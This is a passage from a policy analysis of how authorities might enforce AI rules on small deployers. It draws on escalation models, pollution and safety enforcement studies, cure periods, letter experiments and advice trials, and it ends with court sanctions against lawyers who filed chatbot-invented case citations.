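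A group 2 firm that violates saves the compliance cost, c. It risks the fine and also gives up its chance of returning to group 1. Write V1 and V2 for the total future costs a firm expects in each group, and b for the discount factor, the value today of one euro next year. The firm complies when

c ≤ p2·F2 + b·p2·u·(V2 − V1)

The first term on the right is the ordinary expected penalty. The second, which economists call leverage, is the value to the firm of earning its release. An inspection has to happen (p2), the authority has to release the firm (u), and the firm then saves the difference between the two groups' costs from the following year (b).

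Suppose that a period is a year and that p1 = 0.05, F1 = 0, p2 = 0.5, F2 = €10,000, u = 0.5 and b = 0.95. The fine alone would persuade firms with compliance costs up to €5,000. To calculate the leverage, take a firm that violates in group 1 and complies in group 2. Its expected costs are

V1 = b·[(1 − p1)·V1 + p1·V2]

V2 = c + b·[(1 − p2·u)·V2 + p2·u·V1]

Subtracting the first line from the second gives

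V2 − V1 = c ÷ (1 − b + b·p1 + b·p2·u) = c ÷ 0.335 ≈ 2.99c

The condition for complying then becomes c ≤ 5,000 + 0.2375 × 2.99c, which holds for any c up to about €17,200, so leverage has more than tripled the effect of the fine.

A 50% chance of a €10,000 fine would not be enough to make the recruitment agency spend €6,000 a year on compliance, but the added prospect of leaving group 2 would. The result is more striking for the recruiter who works alone, whose fine cannot exceed €6,000. In group 2, leverage raises the most that this recruiter would spend on compliance from €3,000 to about €10,300.

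No firm in this example pays a fine, because firms in group 1 face none and firms in group 2 comply. That would suit an authority that is reluctant to ruin small firms, as long as firms believe it would impose the €10,000 fine.

### Why escalation reaches so few firms

The same firms violate whenever they are in group 1, because there is no fine there and complying gains them nothing. The share of firms that comply is the share in group 2. A firm spends an average of 1 ÷ p1 = 20 years in group 1 before an inspector catches it, and then an average of 1 ÷ (p2·u) = 4 years in group 2. It complies for four years in every 24, so one firm in six is complying at any time.

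The table shows what happens to 10,000 such firms as the authority inspects group 1 more or less often. The last row uses the very rough estimate of New York City's detection rate for hiring tools.

| Chance of inspection in group 1, per year | Share of firms in group 2, and so complying | Highest compliance cost a group 2 firm will bear | Inspections per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 50% | €9,100 | 3,750 |
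| 5% | 16.7% | €17,200 | 1,250 |
| 1% | 3.8% | €25,000 | 288 |
| 0.3% | 1.2% | €27,500 | 89 |

As inspections in group 1 become rarer, leverage over firms in group 2 grows, because they have more to gain by returning to group 1. But fewer firms are ever in group 2, so the leverage affects fewer of them. When there are many small deployers that inspectors rarely visit, escalation can make a firm comply after an authority finds it, but does little about the firms that haven't been found.

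It still uses inspections better than treating every firm alike. If the authority spread the same 1,250 inspections evenly over all 10,000 firms, each firm would face a 12.5% chance of a €10,000 fine. The average expected fine would be €1,250, so no firm with a compliance cost of €6,000 would comply.

The authority could keep firms in group 2 for longer. If it lowered u from 0.5 to 0.1, the average stay would rise to 20 years and half of all firms would be complying. But the reward for complying would come later, so group 2 firms would comply only if it cost them no more than about €7,400. The authority would also need 2,750 inspections a year.

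A cheaper option for the many small deployers is to move firms into group 2 without first catching them in a violation. A scheme by the economist Lana Friesen does this at random and inspects nobody in group 1. *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) cites a laboratory comparison in which Friesen's rule needed slightly fewer inspections than Harrington's, though Harrington's did well on compliance per inspection. An AI authority could also use group 2 for firms that ignore a letter asking whether they rank applicants with AI, since a missing reply is easier to observe than a violation.

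Another variant adds a third group for habitual offenders, and firms placed in it can never leave. In theory this greatly reduces violations. But if inspectors sometimes wrongly find violations, every firm eventually ends up in the third group, and the authority has to inspect them all. Inspectors will make this mistake more often when judging whether a ranking tool is biased than when checking whether a notice exists, so permanent scrutiny would poorly suit the vaguer duties.

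Regulators can also escalate by auditing a violator's past conduct. In a tax experiment that Cason and Gangadharan describe, people caught cheating became more honest when their past returns were audited than when their future ones were. They could file honestly after being caught, but they could not change returns they had already filed. Pollution regulators can seldom use this approach because they cannot measure past emissions. Colorado's deployers, however, must keep compliance records for three years, so one audit could cover three years of decisions. A firm that had kept no records would be violating a separate duty.

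### Tests of the theory

Cason and Gangadharan tested Harrington's model on 114 students at Purdue University, who each chose 61 times between complying at a cost and violating. Students in group 1 faced a 20% chance of inspection and a fine of 50 experimental dollars. Those in group 2 faced a 50% chance and a fine of 300, for an expected fine of 150. In the most informative rounds, complying cost 200, more than the expected fine in either group, so only leverage could make it worthwhile.

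The model predicted that everyone in group 2 would comply when an inspected, compliant student had a 90% chance of leaving the group, and 63% did. When that chance was 10%, the model predicted that nobody would comply, but 51% did. The higher chance of leaving therefore increased compliance, as predicted, but by 12 percentage points instead of 100. In group 1, the model predicted no compliance, but students complied in 11% of their choices.

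Cason and Gangadharan conclude that people make mistakes, but fewer when mistakes are expensive. They found no statistical evidence that risk aversion explained the results. Some of the errors increased compliance. When complying cost 375, well over twice the expected fine, 36% of choices in group 2 were still to comply if the chance of leaving the group was high, compared with 19% if it was low.

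The students knew every probability and always knew which group they were in. The owner of a small agency would know neither unless the authority explained them. A private list of firms to watch, like the one the US workplace safety agency used to choose whom to inspect, gives firms no reason to comply. The authority would have to write to each firm in group 2 and tell it how often to expect a visit and how to leave the group.

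Raymond (1999) raises a theoretical objection in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*. Harrington assumed that all firms are identical and that the authority knows their compliance costs. Raymond shows that the results do not necessarily hold when only the firms know their costs, as would normally be the case with deployers. In the example above, an agency whose compliance cost was €20,000 would violate in both groups. The authority would keep inspecting it every other year and collecting €10,000 each time without changing the agency's behaviour.

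The puzzle in the pollution records may also have an explanation other than escalation. In *Regulatory Dealing*, Heyes and Rickman (1999) suggest that an agency may tolerate violations in one area in exchange for compliance in another. If complying with each of two rules costs €15,000 and the maximum fine for breaking each is €10,000, a firm will break both. If the agency offers to overlook one violation in return for compliance with the other rule, the firm pays €15,000 to avoid €20,000 in fines. Bad data may also explain part of the puzzle. Heyes cites a 1979 estimate by the US General Accounting Office that only 3% of the sites officially in full compliance with air pollution limits actually were.

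In *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, Nielsen and Parker (2009) asked businesses how an agency had reacted to them during investigations, and found little sign that it practised tit for tat. Where it did, a small amount of evidence suggested that this improved firms' behaviour, but none suggested that it improved their attitudes. A gentler version of responsive regulation, modelled on restorative justice, had clearer effects on attitudes but none on behaviour.

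Parker and Nielsen found that businesses managed compliance better when they saw Australia's competition and consumer regulator as both strong and fair, but only a minority did. *An Empirical Study of the Implementation of Trade Practices Compliance Systems* describes the survey behind these findings, which covered 999 of the largest businesses in Australia, so the findings are weak evidence about small deployers. The nearest study of small organisations is Braithwaite and Makkai's study of nursing homes, where perceived detection had a weak link with compliance and the severity of sanctions had none. If AI deployers are similar, the closer inspection in group 2 would matter more than the larger fine.

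### Escalation in American air pollution enforcement

The strongest evidence for escalation comes from enforcement of the US Clean Air Act. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and its state partners classify each plant as compliant, a regular violator or a "high priority violator". A plant enters the high-priority class through a serious or repeated violation and can leave only after it has resolved all its outstanding violations.

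A working paper by Blundell and colleagues (2018) describes how this affected a large Texas oil refinery. In 2011, somebody closed a valve that should have stayed open, and the resulting leak put the refinery in the high-priority class. The next year it had a minor release much like earlier ones, but regulators doubled the fine. Further releases brought more fines until the refinery had made two investments in pollution control, and in 2013 it returned to normal scrutiny.

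Records for 2007 to 2013 show how steep the steps are.

| Status of plant | Chance of inspection per quarter | Average fine per quarter |
|---|---|---|
| In compliance | 8.5% | $40 |
| Regular violator | 23.4% | $610 |
| High priority violator | 39.6% | $8,050 |

Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer used these records to estimate what investments, fines and high-priority status cost plants, and then simulated other policies. The published version of their paper, *Escalation of Scrutiny* (2020), reports that removing the escalation would raise the damage from pollution by 164% if total fines stayed the same, and that fines would have to rise by 519% to keep the damage constant.

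Escalation works so well because plants have different compliance costs. A low fine is enough to move a plant that can fix its problem cheaply, and the authority can keep heavy fines for the few that hold out. In the working paper's model, removing escalation raised damage by only about a fifth when all plants had the same costs, but by 167% when costs varied. This partly answers Raymond's objection. Unknown compliance costs may upset Harrington's exact results, but they can also be a reason to escalate, since a firm that fails to comply at the first step reveals that its costs are high. However, doubling the fines for high priority violators cut the damage by less than 3%.

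These figures come from a model rather than an experiment. The simulations changed the fines and removed the separate burden of high-priority status but left inspection policy unchanged, so they do not show what closer inspection adds. The model also assumes that plants do not close in response to enforcement, which is reasonable for a power station but doubtful for a recruitment agency.

The data cover 107,705 industrial plants in seven heavily polluting sectors, including mines, utilities and factories. For almost all of them, an investment in pollution control cost as much as a fine of between $218,000 and $450,000, which is more than everything the agency owns. Even a compliant plant could expect an inspection about once every three years. The EPA therefore had the frequent contact that escalation needs, which an authority that visits 1% of deployers a year lacks.

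### Cure periods as a first step

In Harrington's terms, a cure period sets F1 at zero. A firm that fixes its first violation in time pays no fine, however long the violation lasted. If the law gave every firm this right without exceptions, the recruitment agency could save $6,000 a year by ignoring its duties until a notice arrived. It could then start complying, pay no fine and keep the savings.

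More inspections would not remove the incentive to wait for a notice. Even if the authority visited every firm every year, a firm would still save money by waiting, though for less time. At a 1% annual chance of detection, the notice would take an average of 100 years to arrive. Ayres and Braithwaite discuss a similar result from Langbein and Kerwin, who showed that a rational firm will delay complying if it can negotiate with the regulator later, even when complying would be cheaper than the eventual penalty. They answer that delay must itself bring heavier penalties and more frequent inspections.

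Colorado's 60-day cure period has three exceptions, for knowing violations, for repeated ones and for those that a firm cannot fix.

An owner who has decided to wait for a notice is violating knowingly, so the exception for knowing violations defeats the waiting strategy if the attorney general can prove that the owner knew. If q is the chance of proving it, the agency, which has $150,000 to lose, complies from the start only if p × q is at least 4%. If the attorney general could prove knowledge in half of all cases, p would have to be at least 8%. The exception also gives an owner a reason not to learn the law, because an email from the software supplier explaining Colorado's rules or a question to a trade association would be good evidence of knowledge.

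The exception for repeated violations creates a group 2 only if somebody checks on the firm again. The act sets no higher inspection rate for firms that have used their cure period. If the agency's chance of being caught stays at 1%, its expected loss from a second violation is at most $1,500, and it can go back to ignoring the law. Checking again should take fairly little work, because the attorney general already has the firm's name and could request its records by post. But Colorado has funded so little enforcement that every follow-up would replace a first visit to another firm.

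The scope of the third exception depends on what counts as fixing a violation. A firm cannot give the required advance notice once the tool has influenced a decision. An explanation that arrives a year late is of little use to a job applicant if someone else now holds the job. If the attorney general treats missed deadlines as impossible to fix, the cure period will seldom apply to the act's main duties. If changing the procedure for future applicants counts as a fix, past applicants get nothing and the firm keeps what it saved by not complying.

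When the cure period expires in 2030, the attorney general will be able to seek penalties for a first violation without first giving the deployer time to fix it. At a 1% chance of detection, the agency's expected loss will rise from zero to $1,500 a year, still a quarter of what it saves by not complying. The expiry will matter much more to a large employer, which has more to lose and is easier to find.

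Texas also gives firms 60 days to fix a violation. The provision has no expiry date and no exception for firms that violate the law knowingly or repeatedly. A firm must tell the attorney general in writing that it has fixed the violation and changed its policies to prevent another. If it breaks that promise, it faces a penalty of up to $12,000, which gives Texas a modest second step. Oddly, the law's main prohibitions apply only to firms that act with intent, so the usual reason for a cure period, letting firms correct honest mistakes, is mostly missing. In Colorado, by contrast, an owner could easily fail to send an explanation without knowing that the law requires one.

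### When a free first violation makes sense

A cure period does not weaken deterrence for a firm that does not know the rule. The firm learns the rule from the notice, applicants start receiving explanations within 60 days, and the authority avoids a court case against a firm that would not have fought it. The German experiment with website operators suggests that many firms would respond to such a notice.

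A gentle first step can also help an authority find violations. Ayres and Braithwaite observed that inspectors who arrive as friendly persuaders learn more than those who arrive as tough enforcers. In nursing homes in the United States and Australia, staff gave inspectors a useful tip during almost every inspection. The owner of a small agency would answer a letter about AI more honestly if the first admission carried no fine. However, staff and owners have less reason to talk to an authority that never punishes anyone.

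Whether a cure period does more good than harm depends mainly on how many violators break the law by mistake and how many do so deliberately. An authority cannot tell them apart from outside, but it can separate them by explaining the law to everyone. Suppose that 100 recruitment agencies are breaking Colorado's rules, 80 from ignorance and 20 by choice. If the attorney general wrote to every agency in the state explaining its duties, many of the 80 would probably comply. Those that carried on would find it hard to plead ignorance, so they would lose the right to a penalty-free cure under the exception for knowing violations. The letter would raise q for every agency at once, at a few dollars each, and the attorney general would then need only to raise p to make the threat of sanctions credible.

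An authority could also waive the punishment but still make firms pay what they saved by not complying. The EPA builds its fines from two parts, one for the gravity of the violation and one for what the plant gained by it. If a cure period waived only the first part, an agency caught after two years would still pay the $12,000 it had saved. This is fair to competitors that complied all along, and it removes the profit from waiting for firms that the authority catches, though not for those it never catches. A firm that made an honest mistake for ten years might not have the $60,000 it would owe, so an authority would need to cap the amount or spread the payments.

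### Closing and reopening under a new name

Escalation relies on a firm being unable to escape its record. In the worked example, being in group 2 rather than group 1 costs the agency 2.99 × €6,000, or about €17,900, over its remaining life. If winding up the company and registering a new one costs less than that, the owner can save money by doing so, because the new company starts in group 1 with a clean record.

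The option of a fresh start weakens escalation even for owners who never use it. If a fresh start costs €1,000, the difference between V2 and V1 cannot exceed €1,000, because no owner would bear more than that to stay in group 2. Leverage then adds at most 0.2375 × €1,000, or about €240, to the €5,000 that the fine supports, and the agency no longer complies. Winding up the company may also let the owner avoid the fine.

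A paper mill cannot easily start again, because its machinery and permits tie it to one place, but a recruitment agency's main assets are its staff, its clients and a software subscription. An established agency with long contracts and a known name would probably lose far more than €17,900 by starting again, while a recruiter who works alone might lose almost nothing. The smallest firms can therefore escape sanctions this way most easily, and they are also the hardest to fine.

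There seems to be no good evidence on how often small firms close and reopen to avoid regulators. The closest research is on large American companies, some of which put their riskiest activities into subsidiaries with few assets so that a penalty could not reach the parent. Heyes cites evidence that the practice was significant.

To stop owners from escaping a bad record by starting a new firm, an authority could attach the record to people as well as companies. A new firm with the same owner, directors or business address would then inherit the old firm's place in group 2. An authority could instead start every new firm in group 2, but that would penalise genuine newcomers. If 1,000 of 10,000 deployers were new each year, inspecting half of them would take 500 visits, most of them to genuine newcomers.

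The agency also has less leverage over a firm that may soon close, because the firm cares less about its future treatment. If one firm in ten closes each year for unrelated reasons, the effective discount factor in the example falls from 0.95 to 0.855, and the highest cost that a group 2 firm will bear falls from €17,200 to about €10,700, which would still be enough for the agency.

### The records that escalation requires

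Air pollution enforcement relies on several linked sets of records, which Blundell and colleagues describe in their online appendix. A master register gives each plant a permanent number, an address and an industry code. Another set lists every inspection, notice and fine with its date. Two more show whether each plant complied each quarter, and when it entered and left the high-priority class. Without the register, an inspector could not tell that this year's violator is the plant warned three years ago under a slightly different name.

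Even after decades of use, these records had gaps. The log did not always show when a plant had resolved a violation, and some states had at one time failed to report ordinary violations. When inspectors had not visited a plant on schedule, its status became "unknown", and the researchers counted it as compliant. This assumption is tolerable where visits are frequent. For AI deployers, nearly every firm's status would be unknown, and an authority that treated those firms as compliant would have almost none to escalate against.

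The first step also has to rest on solid evidence. Baldwin and Black note that British fisheries inspectors gave written warnings only when they had evidence that would probably have stood up in court. Meeting that standard makes warnings slower and more expensive, but a firm facing a heavier penalty for a second violation is likely to dispute that the first one happened.

An AI authority would need details that a pollution register lacks. Each violation record should include the tool's name, its version and the date, so that it is possible to tell later whether the agency repeated an old violation or an update caused a new one. It should also name the owner and directors. In the EU, national authorities would have to share these records, because an agency warned in one country can open an office in another.

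## Advice, warnings and cooperative compliance

Some small firms break the law because they don't know it, some because they expect to profit, and some because they know the law but cannot comply with it. The owner of the 20-person recruitment agency, for example, may want to send rejected applicants the explanations Colorado requires but be unable to write them, because only the software supplier knows what data the tool uses and a letter about the law would not provide that information.

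### Why small firms break rules

Yapp and Fairman (2006), in *Factors affecting food safety compliance within small and medium-sized enterprises*, studied catering businesses in England and Wales (roughly 80, judging by the paper's counts). They read each firm's inspection history at the local council, interviewed the owner and assessed the premises themselves, so they did not have to rely on the owners' accounts of hygiene.

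The study found few if any owners who broke the rules as a business calculation. About 62% lacked the knowledge to comply. A quarter had never heard of "hazard analysis", the legal duty to work out which steps in a kitchen could make food unsafe and control them. One publican preferred checking food with a finger to using a thermometer. Only 16% had effective management systems, and most of those businesses employed more than 50 people.

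Another 1980s label for offending firms is the "political citizen", which breaks a rule because it thinks the rule unreasonable. Some 83% of the caterers distrusted the rules or the inspectors enough to ignore a requirement deliberately, but Yapp and Fairman concluded that their objections mostly came from not understanding the reasons for the rules. The owner of one pub, for example, could not see why cracked floor tiles mattered when nobody prepared food on the floor. Owners who had attended a seminar or received an advisory visit complied with more of the requirements, although keener owners may also have been more likely to attend.

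About a fifth of the owners blamed money and 54% blamed time. The researchers suspected that both complaints partly reflected how little priority the owners gave to food safety. Three-quarters felt a duty to obey the law, but to most of them this meant fixing whatever the inspector had listed on the last visit, and over two-thirds waited for an inspector to tell them what was wrong. Waiting works if an inspector comes every year or so. If an AI authority visits 1% of deployers a year, most firms that wait to be told will never hear anything.

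Expected costs and benefits played a larger role in research on Danish farmers. In *Motivation for Compliance with Environmental Regulations* (Winter and May, 2001), awareness of the rules was critical to whether farmers complied with environmental requirements. A sense of duty and the opinion of others mattered about as much as the expected costs and benefits. A follow-up, *Information, interesser og miljøregulering* (Winter and May, 2002), found that information helped farmers comply, but less than its supporters might expect. People seem to need to know a rule to obey it reliably, but knowing it is often not enough.

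AI increases the number of firms that know the rules but cannot follow them. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) argue in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that regulation assumes the user of a system can foresee and control its risks. With AI, the developer may keep the relevant knowledge confidential, or may lack it too, because some faults appear only when several companies' components run together. An agency that cannot examine how its ranking tool works is in roughly this position, even if its owner wants to comply.

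| Why the agency sends no explanations | What could change this | What probably would not |
|---|---|---|
| The owner does not know about the duty | A letter or visit that states it plainly | A higher maximum fine that the owner has never heard of |
| The owner lacks the information or the staff | Templates, documents from the supplier, more time, a simpler duty | A reminder of the law |
| The owner expects to profit from ignoring the duty | A higher chance of detection, with a penalty the firm can pay | Advice, unless it makes detection seem more likely |

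The reasons for not complying can overlap. An owner who finds the rules confusing has less incentive to work them out if nobody ever checks. The authority's first message therefore has to work reasonably well for all three kinds of owner.

### Letters with and without a threat

The EPA faced a similar difficulty with its rules on lead paint. Contractors who disturb paint in homes built before 1978 must hold a lead-safe certificate. They apply online and confirm that their staff have the right training. In California, only about 3% of the contractors likely to need a certificate had one. The EPA made just over 1,100 lead-paint inspections a year nationally, which covered less than 0.5% of renovators.

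The EPA had no money for more inspections, so it tested letters. *Sending a Message* (Short, Toffel and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. In January 2023, the EPA wrote to 20,000 California contractors without a current certificate. It included everyone whose certificate had lapsed and chose the rest at random from state licence records. Another 5,000 contractors received no letter. All the letters explained the rule and how to comply, and one version contained only this. A second added that the EPA gave priority to inspecting firms without certificates and that many of those inspected ended up paying penalties. A third added that the retailer Home Depot hired only certified contractors for work covered by the rule, and a fourth described what lead does to children. The table shows the share certified four months later.

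| Letter | Never certified before | Certificate had lapsed | All contractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Information only | 2.2% | 10.0% | 4.0% |
| Information and threat of inspection | 3.3% | 9.6% | 4.8% |
| Information and moral appeal | 1.9% | 7.6% | 3.3% |
| Information and business opportunity | 1.5% | 5.7% | 2.5% |

The threat worked best overall, although the EPA had not made enforcement any more likely. It did better than plain information only among contractors who had never held a certificate. Short and colleagues suggest that these contractors had thought the EPA did not know they existed, and that a letter addressed to them by name corrected this. Those with lapsed certificates may already have known how rare inspections were, or may only have needed a reminder. The threat did not deter them from renewing, which is some evidence against the view that threats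 destroy the goodwill of firms inclined to comply. The moral appeal did worse with this group than plain information, perhaps because it implied that they were harming children when they had only let paperwork lapse.

The plain letter had more than four-fifths of the effect of the threatening letter. However, the plain letter also mentioned the possible penalties, without stressing them, so the experiment did not test advice from an authority that never punishes anyone.

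If the EPA had sent the threatening letter to all 178,728 likely contractors in California who had never been certified, and they had responded at the same rate, about 5,800 more would have obtained certificates, nearly doubling the number certified in the state. At $2 a letter, each extra certificate would have cost about $60.

Still, more than 95% of recipients did nothing within four months. The letters to German website operators worked far better, but those researchers knew that each recipient had the fault. The EPA was guessing from licence types and probably wrote to some contractors who never touch old paint. Writing to every recruitment agency about ranking tools would involve similar guesswork, so an AI authority should expect a response nearer to the Californian one. A certificate also shows only that a contractor has filled in a form, and nobody checked whether the newly certified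 contractors handled paint more safely.

Letters that compare a firm with its peers have improved compliance among American wastewater plants. Short and colleagues decided against using such letters with contractors because so few had certificates that the comparison would have made breaking the rule look normal. An AI authority would have the same reason to avoid them in the first years of a law.

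### Advice and inspection compared

The closest thing to a direct test of advice against inspection is a 2019 trial in which the Norwegian Labour Inspection Authority took part. It covered home-care services run by 96 municipalities, most of them with 20 to 100 care workers. Researchers randomly assigned each municipality to an inspection, a guidance workshop or neither. At each half-day workshop, managers and staff representatives from five to seven services described their problems to two inspectors, who explained what the law required. In the inspection group, inspectors gave three weeks' notice, worked through a checklist on workload, organisation and physical strain, and ordered the services to correct any breaches. They also gave advice during the visit, so the trial compared advice alone with advice backed by orders.

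The inspectors found breaches in 28 of the 29 municipalities they visited, seven on average. Afterwards, 97% of managers in the inspection group said that they had improved working conditions or soon would, compared with 81% in the group that received nothing and 78% in the workshop group (Johannessen, Knardahl and colleagues, *Do regulatory tools instigate measures to prevent work-related psychosocial and ergonomic risk*, 2022). Attendees rated the workshops 3.9 out of 5 for usefulness, close to the 4.1 for the inspections, so an authority that relied on feedback forms would have thought the workshops a success.

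Managers may have overstated what they did, and only 124 gave usable replies. Despite the actions they reported, Garshol, Knardahl and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of the Labor Inspection Authority's regulatory tools on physician-certified sick leave*, found no significant effect of inspections or workshops on employees' health or sick leave. An earlier paper from the same trial found none on working conditions. Inspected services had 11% fewer days of sick leave for the relevant illnesses than the comparison group, after adjustment for earlier absence, but the margin of error runs from 50% fewer to 59% more. Only 42% of employees answered the first survey, nearly two-thirds of those later dropped out, and the COVID-19 pandemic began partway through. The trial is therefore too imprecise to rule out an effect from inspections or workshops.

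Garshol and colleagues also point out that a missing guard rail is easier to notice and fix than a badly organised job. The same could be true of AI law. Telling the agency to add a notice is much easier than telling a consultant how to oversee a ranking tool properly, especially if the law gives little detail on what proper oversight involves.

Washington State allows a larger comparison because its labour department inspects employers and also sends consultants to those that ask for one. Baggs, Silverstein and Foley (2003), in *Workplace health and safety regulations*, found that workers' compensation claims fell by over a fifth at fixed workplaces that had been inspected and by about 7% at those with no visit. They found no clear effect of consultation. Foley and colleagues later repeated the comparison with data for 1999 to 2008, separating inspections that ended in a citation from those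 that did not. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, a systematic review, classes this later study as a before-and-after study with a comparison group. The later study again found firmer evidence for inspections than for consultations, though consultations may also have helped.

Neither Washington study assigned visits at random, which matters for voluntary advice because firms choose whether to ask for it. Suppose that 60 of every 100 violators who ask for a consultation would have fixed the problem anyway, and 70 fix it after the visit. Suppose also that 20 of every 100 violators who are inspected would have fixed the problem anyway, and 50 fix it after the inspection. Consultation has the higher success rate, but it changes the behaviour of only 10 firms in every 100, while inspection changes that of 30. The bias can also make consultation look less effective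 than it is, if firms ask for help because their injuries are rising.

Stafford (2011), in *Do 'Carrots' Work?*, compared regions to try to avoid the bias that arises because firms choose whether to ask for help. The EPA's ten regional offices gave very different amounts of advice to firms that produce hazardous waste. Stafford used records on almost 350,000 of these firms to test whether more advisory visits in a region in 2006 were associated with fewer violations in 2007. The model accounted for the fact that inspectors find violations only where they look.

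More advice was associated with fewer violations among firms producing between 100 and 1,000 kilograms of waste a month, but not among larger producers. For a typical firm in the smaller group, the chance of a violation was 1.7 percentage points lower where regulators made two more advisory visits per 1,000 regulated sites. This fits the idea that small firms need more help than large ones. However, the result was only weakly significant, and the visits were probably too rare to have directly corrected so many violations. Either news of the advice spread widely or the regions differed in some other way. The comparison also depends heavily on one region, covering Colorado and five neighbouring states, which made more than five times as many advisory visits per site as any other. Stafford reports that the results held after excluding that region's large campaign among car repair shops.

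### Whether cooperation weakens enforcement

Critics of cooperative enforcement fear capture, in which officials come to serve the firms they are supposed to regulate. This can happen without bribery, because an official who has told a firm that its notice is good enough will find it awkward to fine the firm for that notice later. Advice also takes time, so a firm that wants to delay can keep asking for more. *Negotiated Non-Compliance*, a 1987 case study by the Australian legal scholar Neil Gunningham, describes how mine inspectors relied on persuasion while workers at an asbestos mine went on breathing dangerous dust.

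Some of the evidence on small firms supports the critics. When council officers helped caterers write their hazard plans, the owners tended to see the plans as the officers' responsibility. Stafford found that states with advice programmes were less likely to inspect the very smallest waste producers, so advice may have replaced inspection for these firms. The same substitution is a serious risk for AI law, because an authority with few staff can easily run webinars and count attendees. In New York City, the "education-first approach" to hiring tools came with almost no detection.

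Defenders of cooperation reply that a firm that expects a fine for every fault will do the minimum the rules require and hide its failures. One publican told Yapp and Fairman that the aim with hygiene inspectors was to "keep them out of here for as long as possible". Winter and May found that coercive inspectors could make farmers' compliance worse. The information an AI authority most needs, such as how often a consultant overrules the tool, is also the easiest for a frightened owner to withhold.

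Yet the Danish research does not favour leniency either. Winter and May found that formal inspections, in which officials are precise about what the rules require, helped up to a point. *Regulatory enforcement and compliance* (May and Winter, 1999) found that an agency's enforcement choices influenced farmers more than the style of individual inspectors did. The caterers' complaints also count against leniency. One baker had not put flyscreens over the windows as instructed, and noticed that the next inspector never mentioned it. Many owners took such lapses as proof that the demand had not been important. An authority can therefore be friendly during inspections as long as it records its demands and checks whether firms have met them.

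An authority can limit capture by separating its advisers from its inspectors, as in the free consultation service that the US government funds for small employers. Consultants issue no fines and normally keep their findings from the inspectors, so owners can safely admit a problem, but an employer that asks for a visit must agree to correct any serious hazards. However, the authority's advisers may then know about violations that its inspectors cannot act on.

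The comparisons best support advice from an authority that is visibly willing to punish. Information alone influenced some contractors, and probably some small waste producers. In Norway, managers who received guidance without orders reported no more action than those who had no contact at all. No study here shows that an authority can give up inspections and rely on advice, and Short and colleagues cite a study of wastewater plants in which sanctions became less effective as the regulator's general approach grew more cooperative. But inspectors will never reach most small deployers, so the authority's practical choice is usually between sending these firms a letter and doing nothing, and a letter is clearly better.

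### Guidance, helpdesks and sandboxes for AI

The help now available to small deployers is mostly websites. The European Commission opened an online service desk for the AI Act in October 2025. Firms can search the text of the Act, send in questions, and use a "compliance checker", where they answer questions about their system and get a list of duties that may apply. South Korea set up a helpdesk when its AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Both suit an owner who has heard of the law and wants to know whether it covers a ranking tool.

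Helpdesks and online checkers do much less for an owner who has not heard of the law. The caterers who had never heard of hazard analysis would not have searched a government website for it. They learned about the rules mainly from inspectors, and sometimes from trade associations or consultants. A helpdesk for AI law therefore depends on somebody sending firms to it, for example by writing to every recruitment agency with a link to the checker. The total number of questions the desk receives would be a poor measure of whether this is working, because law firms and software companies can generate most of them. The desk would have to record how many enquiries come from small deployers, and whether those firms changed anything afterwards.

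A regulatory sandbox offers more intensive help. It is a programme in which a firm develops or tests a product under a regulator's supervision, with some protection from penalties. The AI Act as passed in 2024 required every member state to have at least one AI sandbox by 2 August 2026. Small firms get priority and generally pay nothing. A participant that follows the authority's guidance in good faith cannot be fined under the Act for what it does in the sandbox, though it remains liable for any harm to others. Texas has created a sandbox in which approved companies can test AI systems for up to 36 months.

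These programmes are designed for developers. Under the AI Act, a deployer normally enters a sandbox only as the partner of a developer that has applied. The recruitment agency has no product to test and would gain little from months of supervision. Capacity is also a problem. If a national sandbox took 20 firms a year, it would need 500 years to admit a country's 10,000 deployers. A sandbox could still help small deployers indirectly if a developer left it with a safer tool and clear instructions that hundreds of agencies could follow.

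Such instructions matter most to owners who know the law but cannot comply with it. A helpdesk can tell the agency that it must disclose where its tool's data came from, but the helpdesk cannot look up the source. Reed and colleagues argue that regulators should extend the rules to companies further up the supply chain while keeping the user primarily responsible. Without that change, more advice to deployers may only inform them of duties they cannot fulfil.

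### Lawyers who cite cases that do not exist

Lawyers are unusual among small users of AI because their violations are likely to be detected. Chatbots sometimes invent judgments with plausible names and dates, and some lawyers have cited these in court filings without checking them. This breaks a duty that predates AI, which is to make sure that cited cases are real. The opposing lawyer has a strong incentive to look up each case, the judge's staff may also check, and a search of a legal database usually shows within minutes whether a case exists. Rejected job applicants have no comparable incentive, help or quick way to check how an employer used AI.

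The best-known early case is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their small firm $5,000 in June 2023. One of the lawyers said he had not realised ChatGPT could make cases up. Other American courts have ordered two lawyers to pay $3,000 each, a California appeal lawyer to pay $10,000, and two larger firms to pay about $31,000 jointly. Some judges have only issued a warning, while one in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case and publicly reprimanded them.

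A public database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed about 120 decisions involving invented material in May 2025 and more than 500 by that November. The database covers many countries and includes people who represented themselves. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford examined 114 American cases involving lawyers in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* (2025) and found that about 90% of the law firms were solo or small practices. Such practices handle much ordinary litigation, so this does not prove that their lawyers are more careless, but those lawyers are less likely to have a colleague, a librarian or an expensive database to help them catch mistakes.

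It would be easy to conclude from the rising count that sanctions do not work. The number of known cases, however, is the product of three things:

cases = filings prepared with AI × share with an invented citation × chance that somebody notices

Suppose that lawyers prepare 10,000 filings with AI in one year, that 2% contain an invented citation, and that courts notice half of these. That makes 100 cases. The next year, lawyers prepare 40,000 filings with AI, publicity about fines cuts the error rate to 1%, and courts notice 60% of the errors. The count rises to 240 even though the error rate has halved. Lawyers' use of AI and judges' awareness of the problem have in fact both grown quickly, so a rising count is consistent with sanctions that work and equally with sanctions that have no effect. To find out which is true, researchers could take a random sample of filings from each year and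 look up every citation. This test would be far harder to run on hiring tools.

Most of the lawyers caught seem to have trusted the tool or run out of time, rather than decided that checking wasn't worth the money. If checking a brief takes an hour and costs $300, and an invented citation has a 50% chance of bringing a $5,000 fine, a lawyer who suspects that the brief contains one saves money by checking. The potential damage to the lawyer's reputation is a further reason to check. A larger fine would probably change lawyers' behaviour less than software that automatically flags unknown cases, or a form on which they must confirm, before filing, that they have read each case. Several American judges have required a statement of this kind since 2023.

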